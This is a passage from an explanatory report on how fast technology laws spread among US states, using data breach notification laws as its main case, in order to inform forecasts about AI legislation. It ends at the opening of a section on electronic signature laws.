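# How Long Technology Regulation Takes to Spread Across Jurisdictions: Base Rates and What They Imply for AI Law

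## How the spread of a law is measured

When one American state enacts a new kind of law, other states often enact something similar over the following months or decades, a process political scientists call policy diffusion. They have studied it statistically since the 1960s, mostly in the United States, where fifty legislatures face similar problems and keep dated records of the laws they pass. State legislatures began to pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in large numbers only in the 2020s, so forecasts of how far those laws will spread have to be based mainly on older laws.

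When one state has passed a law, a forecaster may want to know how many states will have it in five years. A sensible first step is to look for a base rate, meaning how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. The cases the forecaster picks as comparable form the reference class, and two people who disagree about a forecast often disagree about which cases belong in that class. "Fast" needs a definition before any of this is useful, and some of the natural definitions are misleading.

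### A country of ten states

A hypothetical country has ten states, A to J. State A is the first to enact a law, and the year it does so is counted as year 0. B follows in year 1, C and D in year 2, none in year 3, E and F in year 4, and G in year 5. H, I and J have not enacted the law when a researcher measures its spread at the end of year 5.

| Year | States without the law at the start of the year | Enactments | Total with the law | Annual adoption rate |
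|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 11% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 25% |

A state's adoption lag is the time from the first adopter's enactment to its own, which is one year for B and five for G. To compare whole laws, researchers can use the lag of the state at a fixed position in the order of adoption. In this example, the time to the fifth state is four years, because that state acts in year 4. For real American laws, the equivalent measures are the times to the 10th and 25th states, with the first adopter counted as number one.

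The annual adoption rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the share of states still without the law that enact it in a given year. Years 2 and 4 each saw two enactments, but the rate was higher in year 4 because fewer states remained. Over the whole period, states had 33 yearly opportunities to enact the law (9 + 8 + 6 + 6 + 4) and did so six times, an average of 18 per cent a year.

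The six followers took three years on average, but this understates how long states in this country take to follow because it leaves out H, I and J. In year 5, all anyone knows about their lags is that they will exceed five years, if those states ever act. If H enacts in year 8, I in year 12 and J never, the average rises to 4.75 years. At the end of year 2, it would have been 1.7. This problem is called censoring, and it arises because the later adoptions of a law that is still spreading have not yet been observed. Averaging only the states that have already acted makes a law look faster than it is, and the error is larger for younger laws. The time to the 10th state avoids the problem once a tenth state has acted. The annual adoption rate also accounts for it, because states that have not acted stay in the denominator.

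Censoring affected even the results of the article that founded the field, Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969). Walker collected adoption dates for 88 programmes, from the licensing of beauticians to air pollution control, each of which at least twenty states had enacted before 1965. His main aim was to rank the states by how quickly they adopted new programmes (New York came first and Mississippi last), but he also measured how the speed of adoption had changed. Between the programmes of 1870–1899 and those of 1930–1966, the average time from the first adoption to the last fell by about half, from 52.3 years to 25.6, while the average time to the 20th adoption fell only from 22.9 years to 18.4. Walker attributed most of this difference to slow states that had begun to react sooner, under the influence of federal grants and professional associations. He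 acknowledged in a footnote that part of it was an artefact, because the last states to adopt the newer programmes had not yet had time to do so.

Walker treated a state's readiness to innovate as a fairly stable trait. Gray (1973) found that it varied by issue and period, which is one reason to build a reference class from similar laws rather than from a state's general reputation.

Two decades later, Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, borrowed event history analysis from other social sciences and biology. Most researchers now use this method. Earlier studies had compared states by the year they adopted a law, which could mean explaining a recent adoption by the state's characteristics decades before. In event history analysis, the researcher builds a table with one row for each state in each year it could still adopt the law, and marks the row 1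 if the state adopted that year and 0 if it did not. A regression then estimates how a state's politics, its finances and its neighbours' laws raise or lower the annual adoption rate.

Lotteries were a good test because they spread so unevenly. *The Geography, Economics, and Politics of Lottery Adoption* counts fourteen states that adopted one between 1964 and 1975, none in the late 1970s, eighteen in the 1980s and six in the 1990s. A forecaster who projected the recent rate forward from 1979 would have predicted no further adoptions, though the 1980s had more than any other decade.

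### Signature dates and legislative calendars

A statute has at least two dates. It is enacted when the bill becomes law, usually when the governor signs it, and it enters into force when its duties begin to bind. Every state had enacted a data breach notification law by 2018. The first, California's, was signed in September 2002 and took effect in July 2003. Longer gaps are common where companies need time to prepare.

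Confusing the date a law is enacted with the date it takes effect can reverse the order of events. Suppose one state enacts a law in May 2030 that takes effect in January 2032, and another enacts a copy in March 2031 that takes effect at once. The second state enacted its law ten months after the first, but its law took effect first. The enactment date is better for studying spread, because legislators can copy a statute as soon as it is enacted, even if it hasn't taken effect. The effective date matters more to the companies that have to comply, and a legislature can postpone it without changing the number of states that have the law.

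Legislative calendars limit how short the lag between states can be. Most state legislatures open in January and finish by late spring or early summer, and four (Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas) hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. California's legislature works until the end of the summer, and its governor signs many bills in September and October. Most other legislatures have adjourned by then, so most states cannot respond to those laws until the following year. The wait can be much longer in Texas, where the regular session ends around the start of June and legislators do not meet again for about nineteen months unless the governor calls a special session.

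Even a triggering event (a scandal, technical advance or other shock after which adoptions rise sharply) therefore tends to produce laws in the next legislative session rather than the next month. Adoption lags cluster around whole numbers of years. A lack of adoptions in autumn doesn't mean that a law has stalled, and doubling the January-to-June count gives an annual rate that is far too high. Slightly more states can adopt a law in odd-numbered years, when fifty legislatures hold regular sessions, than in even-numbered years, when forty-six do.

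### Why one state follows another

Laws spread at different speeds depending partly on why they spread, such as because legislators see that they work or because a trade association has circulated a draft. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026), a review of 25 years of articles in one journal of state politics, lists four mechanisms that scholars commonly recognise: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. Two other routes, model laws and shared party programmes, matter enough in the American record to treat separately.

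Learning is slow because the first law must operate for a while before anyone can judge it. It can also lead states to drop a law, as in research by Craig Volden, cited by Matthews and Boehmke, in which states, especially ideologically similar ones, abandoned policies that had failed elsewhere. Competition may lead a state to copy a law to attract business, or to refuse it for fear of driving business out. Walker described that fear as one of the most common arguments in state legislatures against regulating companies.

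A state may copy another state's law without any evidence that the law works. In 1945 Governor Walter Edge of New Jersey wanted more time to study a bill against employment discrimination. Then New York passed one. In his autobiography, quoted by Walker, Edge wrote that he acted because he concluded any delay would look like "a mere political expedient".

A model law is a draft statute that an outside body writes for many jurisdictions to enact, which saves legislators the work of drafting their own. Walker gives the example of the "fair trade" laws of the 1930s, which let manufacturers fix retail prices. Twenty states copied California's 1931 statute almost word for word, and ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors. After someone noticed the errors, seventeen states turned to the Arkansas version, which came from a model by the National Association of Retail Druggists.

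In the United States, coercion mostly means federal pressure. In the 1960s the federal government tied highway money to laws requiring motorcycle helmets, and most states complied within a few years. Congress can also stop a law from spreading by passing an act that displaces state law (pre-emption).

Researchers can seldom tell from adoption dates alone which route a law took. Two neighbouring states may pass the same law because one copied the other, or because both had the same problem. Berry and Berry designed their method partly to separate these possibilities, by estimating the effects of neighbours and internal conditions together. How well it does so depends on which internal conditions the researcher includes.

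### The speed of 602 state policies

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) is the broadest recent measurement. It covers the adoption of 602 policies in the 48 contiguous states between the 1950s and 2020. Of these, 549 come from an existing database of state policies and 53 from economists' working papers. The policies fall into twenty areas, including education, crime, health, abortion and consumer protection, but technology law is not a separate area.

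Their model is based on Berry and Berry's. It estimates the probability that a state without a given policy will adopt it in a given year. The baseline probability was 3 per cent a year in each period up to the 1980s, and 5 per cent in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. If 49 states each had a constant 3 per cent chance of following a first adopter every year, about seven would have done so after five years and thirteen after ten. At 5 per cent, about eleven would have followed after five years and twenty after ten. The time to the 10th state falls from nearly seven years to four, and the time to the 25th from about 22 years to 13.

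These figures are probably too high to answer the forecaster's question because of how the sample was chosen. DellaVigna and Kim left out any policy that ended with fewer than five adopters or whose adoptions spanned less than three years. Leaving out policies with few adopters removes the failures, so the rate describes only laws that spread. They also stopped following each policy in the year of its last recorded adoption, so a law that reached twelve states and then stopped spreading contributes only the years up to its twelfth adoption. Leaving out very short spreads could make the figures too low, since it could remove a law that spread across the country in two years, but such laws are rare.

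The acceleration was also uneven. DellaVigna and Kim grouped policies by the period in which the first state adopted them and counted adopters ten years later. Of the policies that began in the 1980s and 1990s, 54 per cent (90 of 167) had ten adopters or fewer, compared with 33 per cent (15 of 46) of those that began in the 2000s and 2010s. About seven-tenths of that decrease was offset by growth in the share with 11 to 20 adopters, which rose from 22 to 37 per cent. The share with more than 20 rose from 25 to 30 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a group of 46. Newer laws therefore reach a dozen or so states sooner than older ones did, but there is no good evidence that they reach a majority sooner. A forecaster who uses the recent speed-up should apply it to the time to the 10th state and be much more cautious about applying it to the 25th.

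Party politics is a likely explanation. For each state without a policy, DellaVigna and Kim checked whether existing adopters were concentrated among the states most similar to it. They measured similarity by geographic distance, by population and economy, by Republican vote share, and by which party was in control. Every measure runs from −1 (similar states have conspicuously not adopted the policy) to +1 (similar states conspicuously have), so the coefficients can be compared.

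| Similarity between states | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control of state government | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Geography continued to predict adoption, but party became the stronger predictor. The party coefficient of 0.64 means that a state with an ordinary 5 per cent chance of adopting in a given year has about a 9 per cent chance if the states under the same party's control have conspicuously adopted, and under 3 per cent if they have conspicuously held back. This applies only where one party holds the governorship and both chambers. In states with divided government, the choices of other divided states did not predict adoption.

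Voters' policy views seem to explain little of this party pattern. When DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of those views to the model, the party coefficient for the 2000s and 2010s fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also looked at states that passed from divided to single-party government. After 1990, such a switch raised the chance of adopting a policy that suited the new governing party, relative to one that suited its opponents, by about two percentage points. Between 1950 and 1989 it had no such effect. They stress that most of their results are descriptive, but this comparison comes closer to showing cause. The reason for the effect is less clear, and they name lobbyists, party rules and organisations that supply "copy-and-paste" bills, such as the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, as candidates for further study.

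A simulation of a policy that starts in California shows the practical effect. With the 1990s coefficients, the policy spreads through the West and to some similar states farther away, such as Florida. With the 2010s coefficients, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. A law that appeals to one party may therefore spread quickly through the states that party governs, then stop once those states have adopted it.

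### S-shaped and R-shaped curves

A constant annual rate is a convenient fiction. Real adoption rates rise and fall over the life of a law, and Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, measured how, using 81 policies that had each reached at least ten states. He fitted a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass had devised in 1969 for the sale of new products. If F is the share of eventual adopters that already have the law, the model can be written as

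dF/dt = (a + bF)(1 − F)

The coefficient a stands for pressure from outside, such as a federal mandate or a national shock, which acts on every state from the first day. The coefficient b stands for the influence of states that have already adopted, which grows with their number. The last term, 1 − F, is the share yet to adopt.

When a is close to zero, there are few adoptions at first because few states have a law to copy. Adoptions then speed up, and slow again as fewer states are left to adopt, so the running total traces an S. When a is large and b is small, adoptions peak at the start and fall every year after. Boushey calls the resulting curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens, R-shaped. His four examples spread at very different speeds, as the last column, calculated from his coefficients, shows.

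| Policy | a (outside pressure) | b (influence of earlier adopters) | Years from 10% to 90% of eventual adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory motorcycle helmets, 1967–85 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Amber Alerts for abducted children, 1999–2006 | 0.00 | 3.01 | 1.5 |
| Charter schools, 1991–2004 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 6.5 |
| Restaurant smoking bans, 1981–2000 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 19 |

Charter schools are closest to the typical case. Helmet laws had federal highway money behind them, and the three policies in the sample that came with major federal grants or mandates had an average a of 0.24, against 0.02 for all 81. Amber Alerts spread faster still, with no outside pressure in the estimate. They were cheap, simple and hard for a politician to oppose. Smoking bans were simple too, but an organised industry opposed them. Boushey found the same tendency in broader groups. The average b was about 1.3 for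 child welfare policies and 0.27 for the licensing of professions. But each group contains only three to eight policies, and the differences between groups are not statistically significant by the usual standard, so these averages are better used to choose which laws to compare than as rates in a calculation.

If eight states adopt a law in its first two years, adoption may be following an S-shaped curve, with the fastest growth still to come, or an R-shaped curve, with the fastest growth already past. It is too early to tell which from the count alone, so it is more useful to know why those states acted. If they were responding to a federal deadline or a single national scandal, the rate of adoption has probably peaked.

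### Laws that are still spreading

Any forecast about a young law relies on an unfinished record. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, tested how reliable such records are. They used 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted, so the later history was known. For each policy, they ran an event history model on the early years only, then reran it each time they added the next year with an adoption, until they reached the end of the record.

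The estimated influence of neighbouring states swung widely until a policy had about 20 adopters, and then mostly settled. Statistical significance (the usual test of whether an effect is more than chance) was less stable. Only 22 of the 83 policies showed a significant neighbour effect at any stage, and some of those did not show it consistently. For laws protecting the victims of sex crimes during trials, the effect was not significant at 30 adopters, became significant soon afterwards, lost significance at around 40 and had regained it by 48. For laws against hazing, the ideology of earlier adopters seemed to matter only when there were between 16 and 19 of them.

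Mallinson had encountered this problem in his own work. In 2018, he and Lee Hannah reported that medical marijuana laws spread along ideological lines, but the pattern disappeared when they repeated the analysis with more years of data. This is probably because early and late adopters have different motives, so a model of the first dozen states explains little about the more cautious majority. Mallinson and Jansa report that studies they review for journals sometimes rest on only 8 to 12 adoptions. They include AI policy among the subjects that researchers should follow over its whole life rather than generalize from its early stages.

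Their test examined which states adopt and why, not how fast, but forecasters can take a rule of thumb from it. When a law has fewer than about 20 adopters, a statistical profile of the kind of state that passes it deserves little weight, and the record of how fast comparable laws spread is a safer guide.

That record leaves out laws that only a few states adopted. Mallinson and Jansa warn of a "pro-innovation bias" in the field, because researchers prefer to study laws that caught on. To include a law, Walker required twenty adopters, Boushey ten, DellaVigna and Kim five, and Mallinson and Jansa 42. A law that stops at three states appears in none of these calculations, but a forecaster looking at a law with a single adopter has to allow for that outcome. The forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that the law gets beyond its first few states and its speed if it does, and the general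 studies supply only the speed.

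## Data breach notification laws in the US states, 2002–2018

A data breach notification law requires an organisation that loses control of people's personal information to tell those people. Its main purpose is to limit identity theft. *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner 2003) reports that victims in the early 2000s usually found out about fourteen months after the thief obtained their details. An earlier warning gives them time to cancel cards and alert the credit bureaus. Supporters also expected the cost and embarrassment of notifying people to push companies into protecting their data better.

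California enacted the first data breach notification law in September 2002, and Alabama became the fiftieth state to enact one in March 2018. Because every state has now acted, none of the adoption times are censored. No state followed California for two years, 33 did so in the next two, and the last four took eight years.

### A break-in at California's data centre

In April 2002 an intruder broke into a server at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center that held payroll records for all 265,000 California state employees. Staff discovered the break-in on 7 May, and the employees heard about it on 21 May. The state Senate had already passed a privacy bill by Senator Steve Peace, SB 1386, on 11 April, and Peace now rewrote it to deal with breaches. In the lower house, Joe Simitian was working on his own breach law. He held hearings and took advice from Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley law professor,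 according to IAPP's *California Sen. Joe Simitian hopes others pick up the privacy torch* (2012), and his companion bill also became law.

SB 1386 passed in its final form by 78–0 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate (Plural Policy, *SB 1386*, 2002). The governor signed it on 25 September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003.

The act covered computerised, unencrypted data that paired a person's name with a Social Security number, a driving licence or state identity number, or an account number and its access code. An organisation had to notify Californians "without unreasonable delay" once it reasonably believed that an unauthorised person had acquired such data, though it could wait if notifying them would compromise a police investigation. Customers could sue if a failure to notify harmed them. As Skinner points out, limiting this right to customers seemed to leave out the state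 employees whose records had prompted the law.

The act applied to any business with data on Californians, wherever the business was. Skinner quotes one commentator who thought it "could create a de facto national disclosure policy", and a law firm advised companies to notify everyone affected in the United States after a breach. If all companies had taken that advice, other states would have had little reason to legislate.

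### Counting the enactments

The table dates each state by the signing of its first breach notification statute, even if the legislature later replaced it.

| Year | States | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | California | 1 | 1 |
| 2003–04 | None | 0 | 1 |
| 2005 | Arkansas, Connecticut, Delaware, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, Louisiana, Maine, Minnesota, Montana, Nevada, New Jersey, New York, North Carolina, North Dakota, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Washington | 22 | 23 |
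| 2006 | Arizona, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Kansas, Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Utah, Vermont, Wisconsin | 11 | 34 |
| 2007 | Maryland, Massachusetts, Oregon, Wyoming | 4 | 38 |
| 2008 | Alaska, Iowa, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia | 6 | 44 |
| 2009 | Missouri | 1 | 45 |
| 2010 | Mississippi | 1 | 46 |
| 2011–13 | None | 0 | 46 |
| 2014 | Kentucky | 1 | 47 |
| 2015–16 | None | 0 | 47 |
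| 2017 | New Mexico | 1 | 48 |
| 2018 | South Dakota, Alabama | 2 | 50 |

These totals differ slightly from those in the fullest recent study, *Red, Blue & Purple Data Breach Laws* (Hamilton and colleagues, 2025), whose appendix lists 19 enactments in 2005 and 13 in 2006. The appendix dates Florida's law to 2014, when the state replaced its 2005 statute, and Illinois's and Ohio's to 2006, when statutes signed in 2005 took effect. A July 2005 bulletin from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Significant Federal and State Legislative Activity Concerning Data Security, Breach Notification*, already lists Florida and Illinois among the states that had acted. The study's footnotes also date Colorado's law to 2018, although its appendix correctly gives 2006.

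Indiana could be counted in 2005 or 2006, because its 2005 statute covered only state agencies and the legislature extended the duty to businesses in 2006. The table counts it in 2005, and moving it to 2006 would make the totals for those years 21 and 12. *State Data Breach Laws Are Much Alike*, from another law firm, Kelley Drye, found that 21 states had followed California by November 2005. Pennsylvania became the 22nd in December, which agrees with the table's count for 2005.

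Dating laws by when they took effect distorts the record much more. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) mostly uses effective dates, and dates Connecticut, Florida, Texas and Vermont by later rewrites. It lists ten states in 2005, fourteen in 2006 and eight in 2007, which looks like a gradual rise and fall. Louisiana's governor, for example, signed the state's law on 12 July 2005, but it took effect on 1 January 2006, according to LSU's *Louisiana Database Breach Notification Law*. Effective dates suit a study of whether the laws reduce breaches, but they hide that 22 legislatures acted in a single year.

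| Position in the order of adoption | Date of enactment | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10th state | June 2005 | 2.7 years |
| 25th state | March 2006 | 3.5 years |
| 40th state | Spring 2008 | 5.5 years |
| 45th state | July 2009 | 6.8 years |
| 50th state | March 2018 | 15.5 years |

In DellaVigna and Kim's recent baseline, policies take four years to reach the 10th state and about thirteen to reach the 25th. Breach notification laws reached the 10th state only somewhat faster, but reached the 25th nearly four times as fast.

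The 33 states that had followed California by the end of 2006 took 3.3 years on average, counting in calendar years. The average for all 49 followers was 4.9 years, so an early observer who ignored censoring would have underestimated the average delay.

### ChoicePoint and the laws of 2005

ChoicePoint was a Georgia company that collected personal records and sold them to other businesses. Criminals posing as legitimate customers had bought files from it. In February 2005 it began warning the people in those files, at first only Californians, because only California required it to. It later said that residents of other states might also be affected and put the total at about 145,000 people.

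Legislators in other states reacted within weeks. By 11 April, at least 28 states were considering bills, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures in *Security Breach Legislation* (2005). By 18 May the number was 34, and six states had enacted laws, according to figures relayed by the security blog Shostack + Friends in *Breach Disclosure Laws* (2005), which credited the ChoicePoint breach with prompting the legislation. *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (Bingisser, 2008) also describes over half the states as legislating in the wake of the breach.

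The timing makes the ChoicePoint breach a strong candidate for the triggering event. Growing identity theft explains the timing less well, because complaints to the Federal Trade Commission had nearly doubled between 2001 and 2002, yet no state followed California in 2003 or 2004. Large breaches were not new either. Those that Skinner lists from early 2003 include the theft of eight million credit card numbers from a processing centre in Nebraska and of 55,000 people's records from the University of Texas at Austin. The Texas legislature was in session when the university lost its records, but it did not enact a breach law until 2005. ChoicePoint's breach was much smaller than the one in Nebraska, but it stood out because the company had visibly warned Californians and no one else.

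Legislative calendars explain little of the burst. The four states without regular sessions in even-numbered years all enacted their laws in 2005, but they were only four of the 22 states in the burst, and all four had met in 2003 without enacting one. Calendars do more to explain the years without new laws. California's law took effect in July 2003, after most legislatures had adjourned, so 2004 was the first session in which they could see it in operation.

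Perhaps the other states were waiting to learn from California. They may have learned that companies could comply, but not that the law reduced identity theft, because nobody knew whether it did. The earliest published national estimate cited in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) appeared in 2011, when 46 states already had a law, and put the reduction in identity theft at about 6 per cent. Vaaler and Greenwood, using data up to 2019, found no lasting effect on breaches or identity theft.

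ChoicePoint may have been one of several similar causes, and this is the hardest alternative to rule out. Davis Wright Tremaine attributed the activity in the states to "several high-profile data breaches in 2005", and California's law may have brought some of them to light. A law that forces companies to disclose breaches creates news about breaches, which gives other states a reason to copy it. It is therefore safer to treat the whole run of disclosures in 2005, beginning with ChoicePoint's, as the trigger.

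Passing 22 laws in ten months took both a trigger and a short statute that legislators could copy. The first laws in Arkansas, Montana, North Dakota and Washington closely paralleled California's, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce Docket Sheet* (2005). An insurance trade group told PropertyCasualty360, for *Data Security Top State Concern* (2005), that most of the later laws used California's as a model too. The extra cost to business was also modest, because a national company already needed a procedure for notifying Californians and could extend it to residents of other states with little trouble.

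For a forecaster, the date of the trigger matters as much as the date of the first law. The 10th state enacted a law about four months after the February 2005 trigger, and the 25th about thirteen months after it. Annual enactments fell from 22 in 2005 to 11 in 2006 and 4 in 2007 before a small recovery in 2008, which is close to the R-shaped curve that Boushey associates with outside pressure. At the end of 2004, only one state had a law, and nothing in the adoption record suggested that half the states would have one fifteen months later.

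### The slowest states

The last six states to pass breach notification laws were Missouri, Mississippi, Kentucky, New Mexico, South Dakota and Alabama. All six legislatures meet every year, so infrequent sessions did not cause the delay. Party control does not explain it either. Four of the six had divided government when they acted and the other two were Republican, but other Republican states had been among the first to follow California. Mississippi came last in Walker's general ranking of state innovators, but that ranking does not explain why Kentucky waited until 2014.

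A more likely reason is that a new law would have changed less by then. Which state's breach law applies generally depends on where the person whose data is lost lives, so after 2010 a company with customers across the country had to send letters in 46 states. It could legally have left out residents of Kentucky or Alabama, but it risked the kind of bad publicity that ChoicePoint had received. Residents of the late states therefore probably got many of the same letters as everyone else, and only breaches at local organisations were likely to go unreported. This explanation is untested, but it fits the incentives and would also account for the lack of urgency once the scandals of 2005 had faded.

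The Equifax breach may have been a second triggering event, prompting the last two states to pass laws. The credit bureau announced the breach, which affected 148 million consumer records, in September 2017. South Dakota and Alabama enacted their laws the following March, in their next regular sessions. But two states are too few to show that the breach was the cause, and New Mexico had enacted its law five months before the announcement.

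### Parties and amendments

Breach laws spread largely regardless of which party controlled a state. Hamilton and colleagues recorded who held the governorship and the two legislative chambers when each state enacted its law. Republicans controlled all three in 12 states and Democrats in 13, while 25 states had divided control. The Indiana entry looks wrong, because Republicans held all three there in 2005. Correcting it would give 13 Republican, 13 Democratic and 24 divided states. The dating errors for Florida, Illinois and Ohio do not affect the count, since the same party controlled each state in both the recorded and the correct year.

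Hamilton and colleagues infer from the large number of laws passed under divided government that a federal law would also have a better chance under divided government. The figures do not support that, because around half the states or more had divided government in the mid-2000s, so about half the laws would have come from such states even if party control had made no difference. It is more useful to know that states under Democratic control and states under Republican control passed nearly equal numbers of laws. A law from a Democratic state spread to Georgia, North Dakota and Texas, all under Republican control, in the first year that any other state adopted it.

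The study also reports that later laws were stricter. Hamilton and colleagues counted how many of three provisions each state's original law contained: coverage of biometric data such as fingerprints, coverage of medical data, and a deadline in days. In a regression, the expected number of provisions rose by about 23 per cent for each year a state waited. But only ten states had any of the three in their original law, and the result depends heavily on a few late adopters. The study's misdating of Florida's law also exaggerates the trend, because the strict 2014 statute was the state's second. Still, the laws of New Mexico, South Dakota and Alabama were stricter than most of those from 2005, which makes sense because their drafters could copy other states' amendments.

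Amendments did more than late adoption to change the law. Hamilton and colleagues counted 35 states that had changed the content of their statutes. Of the 17 states with a fixed deadline in 2018, 12 had added it by amendment. Even in California, the first state to adopt a law, revision was harder than enactment. Simitian, by then a senator, proposed a bill requiring notification letters to explain what had happened and what to do about it. According to *SB 24* (2011), published by his office, Governor Schwarzenegger vetoed the bill in 2008, 2009 and 2010, and his successor signed it in August 2011. Oklahoma's first revision to its 2008 law took effect in January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *2025 Breach Notification Law Update* (2025).

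### One kind of law with different duties

All fifty states impose a basic duty to notify, but few other requirements are common to all of them. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) compares the statutes of the states and the District of Columbia as they stood on 1 January 2026.

| Provision | Jurisdictions with it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Report to the attorney general or another state agency | 36 |
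| Coverage of medical data | 24 |
| Right of individuals to sue over a failure to notify | 24 |
| Coverage of biometric data | 22 |
| Deadline in days for notifying individuals | 20 |
| Coverage of paper records | 9 |
| Free credit monitoring for victims | 6 |

The deadlines range from 30 days in five states, including California and New York, to 60 in another five. States also disagree about what counts as a breach. In Vaaler and Greenwood's table, 33 of the 51 laws apply when someone acquires the data, 14 when someone gains access to it, and four only when there is misuse or a risk of it. Thirty of the 51 excuse a company from notifying people if it concludes that the breach will do no harm. A company might therefore have to notify its customers in California but not those in Arkansas after the same incident.

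These differences may matter more than the basic duty. Kesari compared reports of identity theft in states with and without particular provisions, and estimated that a duty to notify state regulators cut those reports by about 10 per cent, while the basic duty to tell consumers had a much smaller effect. Laws that made companies disclose even low-risk breaches were followed by about 5 per cent more reports of identity theft. On this evidence, a forecast that a law "like California's" will reach half the states could prove correct even if far fewer states adopt the provisions that most reduce identity theft.

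### The federal law that never came

On 26 June 2003, five days before California's SB 1386 took effect and before any other state had enacted a breach notification law, Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced the Notification of Risk to Personal Data Act in Congress. According to Skinner, the bill borrowed much of its text from SB 1386 but left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. It would have overridden inconsistent state laws, except California's. A House bill from the same year would have applied only to banks. The Bush administration preferred voluntary reporting, and neither bill passed.

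The scandals of 2005 increased support for federal pre-emption, especially among companies that now faced a new state law every few weeks. One lobbyist, quoted by the law firm Proskauer, compared the situation to a game of whack-a-mole. In June Senator Jeff Sessions introduced the *Notification of Risk to Personal Data Act* (2005), which had the same title as Feinstein's bill but would have required notice only where a breach posed "a significant risk of identity theft". A Senate committee sent it to the full chamber in October, but it went no further. The prospect of pre-emption does not seem to have deterred the states, which enacted more breach laws that year than in any other.

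Later attempts also failed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved two bills on 3 November 2009 (*Data Breach Notification Bills*, 2009), and the House passed one of its own that December, but no bill passed both chambers. In 2015, President Obama unsuccessfully proposed a national standard with a 30-day deadline. After the Equifax breach, Congress made credit freezes free (Hayes, *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws*, 2020) but still did not enact a general duty to notify. Federal notification rules cover particular groups, such as holders of health data, publicly traded companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

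Pre-emption was probably the main obstacle to a federal law. Businesses wanted a federal law chiefly because it would replace the state ones, and consumer groups objected for the same reason. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, testified against pre-emption in 2009, arguing that states had produced important innovations in consumer protection (EPIC, *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation*, 2011). Each new state law strengthened both sides' arguments, because it raised the cost of complying with many different laws and added protections that a weaker federal standard would remove. Commentators continued to call for a federal law, and a later section examines how predictions of one turned out.

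### Breach notification abroad

Other countries adopted the duty more slowly than the American states, usually as part of a broader privacy statute. The European Union imposed it on telecoms companies in 2009, seven years after California's act. South Korea included it in a general data protection law in 2011. Canada enacted a national duty in June 2015, but it did not take effect until November 2018. The EU extended the duty to nearly all organisations in April 2016 through the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. Australia's parliament passed its law in February 2017, more than fourteen years after California's act and after several failed bills. A count of countries would show a burst in 2016 because the EU regulation covered 28 countries with one enactment, whereas the 22 American laws of 2005 were each enacted separately.

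## Electronic signature laws, 1995 onward

Utah enacted the first state electronic signature law, the Digital Signature Act, in early 1995. Within a few years almost every state had some law on the subject, but few adopted Utah's design, and Utah itself later repealed it. Utah thus had less influence on other states than California had on breach notification. The measured speed at which these laws spread depends heavily on whether it is measured from Utah's act or from the text that most states eventually enacted.

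### Paper, ink and cryptography

Many American laws give effect to a document only if it is in writing or signed. The best known is the statute of frauds, an old rule that courts will not enforce certain contracts, such as those for the sale of land, without a signed document. Lawyers doubted whether an email met these requirements. Large companies that sent each other orders by computer avoided the problem by signing paper agreements in advance. *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-SIGN Legislation and the UETA* (Wittie and Winn 2000) describes such agreements as far too costly for strangers who met online.

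The doubt may have been exaggerated. Scoville (1999), in *Clear Signatures, Obscure Signs*, noted that the law was moving towards accepting any symbol a person adopted to authenticate a document. Forgery was a harder problem, because anyone can type someone else's name at the end of an email.

Utah's legislature tried to solve both problems with public-key cryptography. The signer keeps one key (a long string of digits) private and publishes a matching one. Software reduces the document to a short code, which changes if anyone alters the text, and encrypts the code with the private key. The recipient decrypts it with the public key and compares it with a new code computed from the document. If the two match, the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. The match does not show who the holder is, so a company or public body called a certificate authority checks the signer's identity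 and vouches for the key.

Utah's act set up a licensing system for certification authorities, with audits and bonds. Licensing was voluntary, but the act limited liability only for licensed authorities, and courts would presume that a signature verified through one of them was genuine. Signers had a duty to take reasonable care of their private keys.

Other states took a simpler approach. Florida's 1996 law recognised any electronic letters, characters or symbols that a person adopted with the intent to authenticate a document. Technology-neutral laws like this stop anyone from rejecting a signature merely because it is electronic, and leave disputes about who signed to the ordinary rules of evidence. California's 1995 law, which covered dealings with public bodies, fell between the two approaches. It named no technology but required signatures to be unique to the signer, verifiable, under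 the signer's sole control and linked to the data so that any change to the data would invalidate the signature.

### A pioneer with few followers

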